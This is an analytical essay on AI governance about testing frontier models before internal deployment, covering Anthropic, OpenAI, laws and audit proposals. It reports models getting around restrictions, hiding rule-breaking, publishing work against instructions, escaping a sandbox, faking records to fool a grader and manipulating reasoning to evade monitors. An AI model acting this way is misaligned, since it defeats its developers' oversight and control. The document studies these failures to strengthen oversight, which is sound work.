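So far, the test appears to have been right about hidden goals. After a substantial investigation, Anthropic was fairly confident that the models had none and had been trying to complete users' tasks by unacceptable means. But the test didn't reveal how reckless the model could be, and that recklessness caused the trouble.

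Anthropic gives three reasons for the miss. One is that the worst behaviour was rare and arose in long agentic sessions. In the automated audit, one model plays the user and simulates the surroundings for another, and it finds a very long session hard to fake. Rare behaviour also takes many attempts to find. If it occurs in a fraction p of interactions, the chance that a test of n interactions includes at least one case is

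1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Anthropic estimates that early versions broke rules and then tried to hide it in less than 0.001% of interactions. If the rate were exactly 0.001%, or one in 100,000, a test of 10,000 interactions would have about a 10% chance of including a case. A 95% chance would require about 300,000 interactions. A targeted test needs far fewer because it sets up a situation in which the behaviour is more likely, but someone has to think of that situation first.

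Another reason is that restricting access limits what a company can learn. The hold was meant to keep the testing group small, but a small group gives a model a narrower range of work than the whole staff would. Anthropic also thinks the 24-hour limit led the team to focus on the most blatant failures.

The main problem seems to have been that the team didn't test the model in the right situations, and none of these reasons is evaluation awareness. White-box methods do little to fix a poor choice of test situations. Steering can make a model less aware that a simulation is a test, but it can't make a short simulation reproduce a day's work on a networked computer.

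The model had already exploited flaws in its tasks in loosely similar ways during training, but Anthropic could not tell how this would carry over to real use. At least one of the incidents it highlights took place in a behavioural test with a simulated user, on a version that staff were already using. So some of what the company learned after 24 February came from further testing, which it could perhaps have done before giving staff the model.

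Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published alongside the system card, reports that the company found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not think the errors posed significant safety risks with this model, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones. By then, staff were using the model heavily for coding and generating data, often as an autonomous agent. The model had the opportunity to attempt most of the harmful actions the company was worried about.

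Anthropic still considered the 24-hour test worthwhile and promised to repeat it for future models. The company planned to rehearse on an earlier snapshot, so that faults in the tests would not use up the 24 hours, and to run more tests inside the real agentic tools.

### Later Claude models

Public documents don't make clear how far Anthropic has kept this promise. Neither its June system card for Mythos 5 nor its September card for Mythos 5.1 has a section on a test before internal use. This doesn't prove that the company skipped the test, since it now covers some of its safety procedures in periodic risk reports.

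Anthropic's August risk report has a section on "pre-internal-deployment review", which a blogger summarises in a long commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). It covers an internal model called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic has no current plans to release Model 2, according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026).

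Anthropic first deployed Model 2 to a limited extent, in places with better controls. The review consisted mostly of discussions among key stakeholders and, out of practical necessity, had a "much shorter duration", presumably compared with a review before release. thezvi gives no figure in hours, so we can't tell whether it was longer or shorter than the review for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also acknowledged that the evidence in such reviews comes mostly or entirely from older checkpoints.

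thezvi welcomes the review but argues that if internal deployment is the biggest danger, the main review should arguably come before it becomes widespread. Starting in well-controlled places does seem an improvement on the Mythos procedure, because the company gets evidence from real work while limiting the damage. Replacing a dozen assessments with discussions looks like a step back.

A lighter review might be reasonable for Model 2, which was a smaller jump in capability than Mythos Preview. But adjusting reviews to the size of the jump requires measuring it. Axios quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer register improvements.

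The later system cards include results from monitored internal use. Mythos 5 got around restrictions to reach a user's goal about as often as Mythos Preview did. Anthropic also saw at least one case in which parallel agents used aggressive tactics against one another over shared resources. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

Anthropic relies on this evidence when it decides whether to release a model. Mythos 5 recognised tests more often than earlier models, but Anthropic still trusted its alignment assessment, partly because pilot use had not revealed frequent or novel problems. Anthropic considered the assessment of Mythos 5.1 somewhat weaker evidence because staff had used that model less. An assessment completed before internal use would have no evidence from such use.

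Internal use reveals only the problems that monitors pick up, so a period with no reported problems is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. According to thezvi, models screen a large share of Anthropic's internal agentic work, and a second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185. In two cases, that stage also discarded most of the genuine problems. Researchers read about 50 of the remaining trajectories (records of an agent's actions) a week.

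### OpenAI's paused model

The model OpenAI paused was general-purpose and could work by itself for very long periods. It had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it.

OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed this. Its usual controls checked one action at a time, but this model could take a series of steps that each looked acceptable and together produced an outcome nobody would have approved.

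After pausing access, OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations. It also found that the model tended not to retain instructions during long runs, and that training it to do so improved its behavior. A new monitor tracked each session as a whole and could pause it until the user had reviewed it.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of internal sessions that had gone wrong, this time with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. This was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards with these failures in mind. The model also didn't always repeat its original misbehaviour in the replay. OpenAI restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

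OpenAI published this account on 20 July, one day before disclosing that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Those agents were running in evaluations that OpenAI was not monitoring in this way, so the attack doesn't contradict its claim about the redeployed model. But the company had not yet applied the lesson everywhere it ran persistent models.

OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, and recommends pairing them with limited, monitored deployment and the ability to pause. This approach worked well enough here, though pausing could not undo everything. In one case the model had published some of its work, a better recipe for training a small model, on a public site against instructions. The work was harmless and OpenAI quickly withdrew it, but outsiders had already seen it and built on it. As with Anthropic's example, this happened in an internal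 evaluation rather than in ordinary staff work.

### Replaying old work with a new model

Replay could in principle show how a model will behave in real work before anyone uses it for that work. Anthropic's hold included a week of real prompts, but the company has published no separate results for them. OpenAI has gone further and measured how accurate its forecasts are.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a method for forecasting how often a new model will behave badly after release. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, deletes the last reply in each and has the new model write another. Automated graders then count how often the new replies contain each kind of bad behaviour, and OpenAI uses this rate as the forecast. After release, it measures the real rate in the same way.

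The full study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour and measured each error as a ratio:

error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast).

The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would have been about 15 or 7. In the largest miss for GPT-5.4, the simulated rate of one behaviour was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated set-up and the real one, and they expect to reduce those differences.

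Comparisons with simpler methods gave mixed results. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, were right for 7. But across all 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation appears most useful when a new model behaves quite differently from the old one, which is when a company most needs a warning.

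Replay also makes tests harder for a model to recognize. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to pick out tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations. Replay removes most of the clues that a conversation is a test, whereas steering tries to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested.

OpenAI also tried the method on internal use, with about 120,000 coding sessions between its employees and GPT-5.4, to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave in the same job. The researchers couldn't let GPT-5.5 act on live systems, because the evaluation might cause the damage it was supposed to predict. Instead, they had another model imitate the tools, and gave that model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access.

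A judge model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. Without these aids, it mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 itself, its rates of misaligned behaviour roughly matched those in real internal use. They forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned in most categories. Reproducing the behaviour of a model already in use is easier than forecasting that of a new one, so the GPT-5.4 match is encouraging but doesn't validate the GPT-5.5 forecast.

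The most serious weakness for an internal-use gate is that the requests are old. People wrote them for a less capable model, and they will give a better one longer and harder work. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of robustness to sudden changes in a model's capabilities. Mythos Preview brought that kind of change, and staff gave it new kinds of work, which may be why a week of old prompts didn't reveal how reckless it could be.

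Replay can also miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. Messages and transcripts are different units, but replay on OpenAI's scale would probably have missed the cover-ups.

The graders also rely partly on the model's written reasoning, so replay could miss a model that has learned to keep its intentions out of that reasoning. An interpretability team could reduce this risk by recording activations during the replay.

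Outside auditors would find this difficult because they don't have the logs. When Williams and colleagues substituted 100,000 public conversations, the average error rose from 1.75 to 2.44. The results are still informative, but they concern chat, and Williams and colleagues note that agentic settings would need separate validation.

### Whether a longer test would have caught more

In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) see the 24-hour test as a strong argument that evaluation before deployment is necessary but can't be the main means of control. They would put more weight on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. OpenAI's experience supports the same conclusion.

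But 24 hours without a proper rehearsal was a poor test of the idea. With three weeks, the team could have built longer sessions, run many more of them and looked for subtler failures. That would have addressed two of Anthropic's three reasons. More time would help much less with the third, the narrow range of work, because ten testers won't reproduce what a whole company does with a model. Replay would cover some of the work they miss.

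The system card lists the main incidents without dates, which would help show how much a longer test could have found. A short, restricted pilot might have caught most of them if they occurred within days, but probably not if they were spread thinly over six weeks and a large staff. Anthropic could also give the early snapshot to a team that knows nothing about the incidents and count how many of the known failures the team finds in three weeks.

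The evidence so far suggests that a longer test would have caught some of the recklessness, since some of the revealing examples at both companies appeared in evaluations rather than in ordinary work. But a company will probably go on discovering the rarest failures, such as the cover-ups, through use.

Even with a better test, Anthropic might well have gone ahead with internal use, since it considered the risk manageable in the end. But with a warning about recklessness, it could have given the model fewer permissions at first and kept it away from jobs where one careless command affects everyone's work.

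## What laws and company policies require before internal use

California's law on frontier AI was already in force when Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally in February 2026. The law let Anthropic decide how to test the model first, for how long and with what evidence. Most of the other rules give developers as much discretion. Several tie their deadlines to a model's release or to the calendar, and the few that could delay internal use rely on the company's own judgement of its evidence.

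### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. It addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that involves the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight, or evading control.

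Each large developer must publish a framework for handling these risks and comply with it. The developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards as part of "the decision to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". It must also describe how it manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

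The clause about extensive use comes close to requiring a check before internal use, because a review has to happen before the decision it informs. But developers write the review procedure themselves, and the law doesn't define "extensively". A pilot with ten researchers might not count, even if they let the model launch training runs. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risk.

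The duties with deadlines require less before internal use. A developer must publish a transparency report, with summaries of its risk assessments, by the time it deploys a new model. California law defines deploying as making a model available to a third party, so internal use doesn't trigger this report. For internal use, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer picks. The office keeps the summaries confidential, and the public can't obtain them through records requests.

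A company can give its staff a new model and announce it publicly within the three months between summaries. If Anthropic had sent a summary on 23 February 2026, the day before its staff got Mythos Preview, the next would have been due on 23 May, 46 days after the company announced the model publicly.

The state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold. The law does not give the state the power to halt internal use.

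Penalizing companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to keep those frameworks vague. If a developer promises to finish an audit before internal use and the audit runs late, using the model in the meantime is a violation. The developer would rarely commit a violation if it promised only to weigh the available evidence.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and the reporting form must record any link to internal use. But the definition is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and presumably cost far less than $1 billion. The agents faked some records, but apparently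 to fool an automated scorer. So OpenAI could plausibly argue that the law did not require it to report the attack.

Whistleblowing may be the quickest way for the state to learn that a company is using a dangerous model. The law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing these risks if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger. An interpretability researcher who audits new models would probably qualify.

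### New York, Illinois and the federal framework

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Maheshwari and colleagues interpret the act, California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice as all requiring developers to plan for the risks of internal use and to report on their safeguards and the remaining risk. This slightly overstates California's reporting requirement, which is to give the state a summary of whatever assessments the developer has made. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. These reports could help the state respond to an accident, but developers file them only after something has gone wrong.

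From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. No earlier state law required this, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit is poorly suited to models that last a few months. A model like Opus 4.8 could start internal work soon after one audit and be replaced long before the next. The law also requires an audit of the developer, which is different from a study of one checkpoint's activations.

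The federal government's voluntary framework ties government access to a model's release date. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the June 2026 executive order behind the framework, which called for government access to top models up to 30 days before release. If staff got a model 42 days before release, as with Mythos Preview, the government would get access 12 days after they did, at the earliest. The 30-day period would never begin for a model that stays internal.

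The US government does have stronger powers. The same article reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. But that decision concerned outsiders' access, and it doesn't establish that the government can stop a company's own engineers from using a model.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal deployment

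European law is harder to interpret and could turn out to be the strictest. The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose models. The Act applies to a system when its provider places it on the market or puts it into service, and putting it into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". Pistillo argues that this could describe a developer that gives an internal system to staff in its European offices. The Act might also apply if staff in California run the system and colleagues in Europe use the output.

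For models, the Act refers only to placing them on the market, which sounds like a release. Pistillo argues that this can include internal use, relying mainly on recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles. Under that recital, if a provider "integrates an own model into its own AI system" and puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". A model that does useful coding or research nearly always runs inside such a system, with tools and permissions. On this reading, the Act would apply from the first day of internal use, even to a model the company never sells.

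There are several objections:

- The same recital exempts models that a company uses for "purely internal processes", provided these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.
- Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes into service or onto the market.
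- In ordinary language, a tool that nobody outside can obtain is not on the market. Pistillo acknowledges this doubt about the broadest reading.

A lot depends on whether helping to build the next model is "essential" for providing a product. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as contributing to every later product, which suggests that it is. A company could reply that it would have built the same product without the model, only more slowly.

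The research exemption seems unlikely to cover a general coding agent, because "sole purpose" seems to leave no room for also fixing bugs in a commercial product. It is more likely to cover a model that only a few researchers use, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. That would be an awkward result, because this kind of model has done the most damage so far.

Pistillo concludes that internal deployment could bring a model or system under the Act unless the research exemption applies, but treats the question as open. If that is right, the Act starts to apply at almost exactly the date that matters for an internal-use gate, since it exempts testing beforehand but not first use.

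The dispute matters less for models that a developer later sells, because the duties for those models cover their whole life, including the time before sale. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice details these duties. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that do agree to go ahead with development, sale "and/or the use of the model" only if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable".

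Of the legal texts here, this one has the wording that can most clearly stop internal use, but the developer makes the determination itself. Signatories must also describe in a Model Report how the model "has been used and is expected to be used", including in developing and evaluating other models. The report goes to the EU's AI Office by the time the model reaches the market, so the regulator may well read about the internal use after it has happened.

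### What companies reported in 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, has asked companies whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. The question was part of its November 2025 survey, which listed OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

OpenAI answered that its outside tests finished after broad internal deployment. One of the other companies had completed all of its outside tests before that point. Another had completed only the tests for cyber-offence, scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims) and situational awareness (its knowledge of its own circumstances).

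In a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, xAI reported no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, reported formal requirements that were less strict than those for release. It ticked five safeguards, including live monitoring of suspicious outputs, while xAI ticked only logging inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. In the November survey, one company answered that it required the same effort for internal and external deployment.

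These are companies' own answers to multiple-choice questions, and the number of safeguards a company selected is little evidence of how well they work. The question about timing covers only outside tests, so OpenAI may have done plenty of its own testing beforehand. None of the answer options mentioned interpretability.

OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute suggest that in 2025 the Preparedness Framework's rule on deploying "High" models applied to external release but not to internal use. When the institute asked what testing OpenAI required for broad internal deployment, the company cited only its stricter rule for the "Critical" threshold, which applies during development.

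### Anthropic's risk report and Mythos Preview

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles catastrophic risk. Under the policy, a risk report covers every model publicly deployed when the report comes out, and internal models only when Anthropic determines that they could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models".

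Anthropic published a risk report with the new policy on the same day it made Mythos Preview available to staff. The report didn't mention the model, and commentators asked why after the system card revealed the date of the internal release in April.

There is a good argument that the report should have included Mythos Preview. Anthropic had seen very large capability gains during training and was worried enough to hold the model back from agentic use for 24 hours. The model then turned out to have hacking skills that Anthropic would not release to the public. It is hard to claim that such a model added no significant risk beyond that of Opus 4.6.

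However, the clause applies only once Anthropic has determined that the risk is significant. By 24 February, the company had run one day of restricted tests and found no coherent misaligned goals. Even in April, it judged the overall risk from misalignment to be very low, though higher than for earlier models. Whether that increase amounts to a significant added risk is a matter of judgment, which the policy leaves to Anthropic.

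It seems unlikely that Anthropic chose the date to keep the model out of the report, though some commentators suspected this. Anthropic could have avoided the question by waiting until 25 February, whereas starting internal use on the day of publication left it unclear which came first. One commentator also asked whether the internal release would have broken the previous version of the policy.

Whatever the reason for the timing, it exposed a weakness in the clause. A report that describes the models in use on its publication date can miss a model first used later that day. Outsiders waited 42 days for the next substantial account, the *Alignment Risk Update* that Anthropic published alongside the system card. In the meantime, early versions of the model caused most of the incidents that the company later described.

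Anthropic has since applied the clause's reasoning more fully, in an August risk report that covered Model 2, which it had no plans to release. But the clause itself only requires a report. It sets no deadline for that report and doesn't require companies to delay internal use.

### OpenAI's three stages

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which top leadership can approve or reject. A board committee oversees these decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI warned that its unreleased model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which would trigger the framework's stricter rule. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also considered its rulebook outdated and was rewriting it.

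OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May to explain how it meets the requirements of SB 53 and the European Code. The framework applies to models that outsiders can use. It covers internal models only "in some cases", and then only for the risks of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". SB 53 requires a framework to address the risks from internal use, and gives getting around oversight as one example. OpenAI appears to have limited its coverage of internal use to that example.

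California can fine a developer for breaking the developer's own official framework. OpenAI keeps the practices that go beyond legal requirements in a separate Preparedness Framework, so breaching those would probably not be a violation in itself. The official framework allows OpenAI to approve a model for "continued development and internal use" when the remaining risk is acceptable, which implies that OpenAI could also refuse.

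OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, comes much closer to requiring a check before internal use. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model has to pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes the policy in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) ("OpenAI publishes three stages of safeguards for AI in development").

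During research, the model stays in a sandbox without internet access. After internal deployment, staff can use it for everyday work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk.

Before that move, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and its monitorability, which is how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour. A model that writes out its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that doesn't. Some tests check for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, while others replay records of staff working with Codex. OpenAI also installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public version will have. When staff use Codex, a tool called Auto-Review must normally check risky actions, and OpenAI monitors all internal use of the model.

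If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release. The Safety Advisory Group can review the decision to move a model from one stage to the next, and the board committee oversees it. Outside testing of the most capable models comes later, before public release, so OpenAI's practice on that point seems to have changed little since the 2025 survey.

Whether OpenAI requires an alignment test also depends on where the work happens. Its research stage includes *using* models as well as training and testing them, as long as they stay in the sandbox. 日本時事新聞 mentions a case in which OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This is internal use by the definition proposed earlier, because the company made the model available for work, but OpenAI's scheme doesn't require an alignment test for it. The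 company relies on containment and monitoring at this stage because it doesn't think alignment alone can prevent harm yet.

Containment is a reasonable substitute when it works. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI now has a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That control would not have saved much time in September if most of the delay came from deciding whether to give the order.

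OpenAI may move the deadline even earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it was still working on a framework for this.

### Google DeepMind's capability thresholds

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses capability thresholds, two of which concern AI research. Pistillo quotes them from version 3.0, published in 2025. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. It reaches the higher one if it could "fully automate the work of any team of researchers" at Google working on AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

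Google DeepMind already reviewed safety cases before releasing models that reached certain thresholds. Version 3.0 of its safety policy also requires this review before large-scale internal deployment of models that reach the AI research thresholds.

A model below the thresholds can still do damage in research, for instance by writing a faulty evaluation. The term "large-scale" is also open to interpretation, as is "extensively" in California's law.

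### Rules on interpretability evidence

None of these rules specifically requires interpretability evidence before internal use.

| Rule | Trigger | What is due | Can it hold back internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Every three months, or another schedule | Confidential summary of any internal-use risk assessment | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Report within 72 hours | No |
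| Illinois SB 315 | Each year from 2028 | Independent audit of the developer | Not through its timing |
| EU Code of Practice | Any stage in the life of a covered model | Developer's finding that the risk is acceptable | Yes, if the developer finds otherwise |
| US voluntary framework | Up to 30 days before release | Government access | No |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Anthropic's finding of significant added risk | Coverage in a risk report | No |
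| OpenAI's three stages | Move out of the sandbox | Alignment and monitorability tests, and a safety review | Yes |
| Google DeepMind's framework | AI research threshold and large-scale internal use | Safety case review | Yes |

A company could use interpretability to meet several of these requirements. A Google DeepMind safety case or an assessment under the European Code might include white-box evidence. Anthropic used steering in its 24-hour test, although no rule named that method.

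OpenAI's monitorability test partly overlaps with an interpretability audit because it measures whether people could catch the model misbehaving. A model that writes down its plans passes partly because of what it writes, but OpenAI has found that Astra can manipulate its visible reasoning. A white-box check could help establish whether the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

OpenAI uses white-box evidence once a model is deployed. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as the first layer of OpenAI's internal monitoring. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the company's first four outside assessors as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, an interpretability company. They will assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside OpenAI. The programme is a pilot, and OpenAI's November account doesn't require the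 company to wait for the results before using a model internally. *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) lists OpenAI's main approaches as fixed evaluations, monitoring and adversarial auditing. An adversarial audit could include interpretability, but OpenAI doesn't list it as a separate approach.

Lawmakers have some reason not to specify a method. Amodei thought in 2025 that it was too early to require interpretability by law, and audits of planted flaws still have low success rates. A law requiring a particular tool could also stay in force after the tool stops being useful.

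It is harder to see why the companies' own rules don't require interpretability audits for the models that worry them most. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for loss of control, though the company still regards these tiers as largely exploratory. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection in a variety of evaluations, including by hiding things from monitors that read its reasoning. At Tier 3, "monitoring the model and its chain of thought cannot reliably detect or rule out" its escape from human control. Under the framework, a model's tier depends mainly on evaluations, expert testing and outside consultation, but by OpenAI's definition a Tier 2 model could evade many of those evaluations.

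## Proposals to make internal use the deadline for audits

Most of the rules in force let a company use a new model internally before its audit is finished. Several groups, including OpenAI, have proposed earlier deadlines. The strictest proposal would halt a training run until the company had argued that it was safe to continue. The least strict would require a written explanation from the company, possibly while staff were already using the model. The proposals also differ in who decides whether the evidence is good enough, what happens if it isn't, and how outsiders could check whether the company had kept its commitments. Nearly all of them concern safety evidence in general, so an interpretability audit would be only part of what is due by the deadline.

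### Safety documentation before training continues

On 28 September 2026, during the pause that followed an agent's escape from training, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which is earlier than the start of internal use. OpenAI calls full safety cases a "north star" and admits they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

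卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training") that the documentation covers alignment, containment and monitoring. The company has to check its datasets and graders, repair practice tasks that reward cheating, and track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. It has to secure the sandbox and the research systems around it, and keep attacking them to find weaknesses. It also needs monitors that reliably catch known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

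Someone from another team then writes a dissent report that points out flaws in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The reviewers are senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The company has to be ready to pause every affected run immediately if a later discovery, such as a new security hole, undermines the argument.

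An individual veto is a stronger safeguard than a majority vote, since a company in a hurry has to persuade its most doubtful reviewer. But all the reviewers work for OpenAI. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees e-mailed top executives about weak security months before the company's models escaped their tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. Under the new guidelines, a dissent report could have forced someone to answer those employees properly, but executives with the same priorities could still have approved the run.

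Outsiders would see little of this, because the documentation goes to internal oversight bodies, such as the board's safety committee, and to auditors. OpenAI also promises to publish what it learns from investigating serious incidents.

An interpretability audit at this stage could catch a disposition to cheat while the company can still change the training. It could also cover dangers that arise before anyone uses the model for work, such as agents escaping from an evaluation. But the model keeps changing after the audit, so someone has to check it again before staff start using it. OpenAI's separate review before internal deployment would be the natural time for that second check.

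### The same assurance for internal use as for release

A simpler rule would require the full release audit by the day staff start working with the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, came close to proposing this in his commentary on Anthropic's August risk report. One company told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it already did this.

The people who approve releases would also approve internal use, and a model that failed the audit would stay with the auditors until the developer had fixed it. This is probably the easiest rule for outsiders to check, because the company would publish the dates when the audit finished and when staff got the model, although outsiders would have to trust both dates.

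The rule can't work if taken literally, because some of developers' evidence for release comes from monitored internal use. Other parts of a release audit, such as tests of resistance to jailbreaks, can wait until release. A workable version would apply the release standard only to risks that exist inside the company.

### Tests for scheming

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues proposed a narrower check: before using highly advanced models internally, companies would test them for scheming and test whether safeguards would keep a scheming model under control. A new Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would supervise the decision to use a model internally.

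After a bad result, the company could still use the model internally, but it would have to apply "appropriate mitigations", which might mean giving the model fewer permissions or restricting it to certain staff. Stix and colleagues treat each measure as one layer of defence among several, so no single test has to be reliable. This makes it easier to include interpretability, which isn't reliable yet.

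Before internal use, the company would also write a system card and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. A government could then learn about a model before the company used it, even if the public never heard of the model, and could compare the card with later events.

The Hugging Face attack and the incidents with early versions of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 apparently involved no hidden aims, which suggests that testing only for scheming would be too narrow. The check should also cover cheating and ignoring instructions, which are easier to test for.

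### A short check before a full audit

Another option is a short check before anyone uses the model and a full audit before access widens. This combines Anthropic's 24-hour hold on Mythos Preview with the staged deployment and repeated authorisation that Verma and Tkeshelashvili recommended after studying that case. Anthropic widened access after only the short check.

Research leaders would decide twice, first on the pilot and then on wider use. If the audit went badly, the company could withdraw the model fairly easily, because few people's work would depend on it yet. The pilot would have to limit the model's permissions as well as the number of people using it.

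Outsiders would find it hard to verify who had access to the model, when they had it and what it could do on their behalf. An auditor inside the company could check the access records, but everyone else would have to rely on the company's account.

### A risk report without a veto

The least demanding proposal is the risk report that Maheshwari and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended in April 2026. The developer would write a report for each substantially more capable or riskier model, arguing that internal use is safe. Their guide offers a single format that companies could use to meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU.

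The company decides whether its own argument is good enough, and nobody can stop it from using the model. After a failed audit, it would have to either hold the model back or write down why it was going ahead anyway. Some executives would be uncomfortable enough about writing this down that they would hold the model back. Regulators could compare the report with what happened later. The company would share indicators of insider threats mainly with regulators, in confidence.

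The company also decides whether a model is "substantially" more capable. Anthropic left Mythos Preview out of its February risk report, which shows how much can depend on that judgement. The guide generally allows a report to focus on the most capable or highest-risk internal model. A company could therefore leave out a slightly weaker model that grades its training data, unless it recognised grading as a high-risk job.

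### Shared capability thresholds

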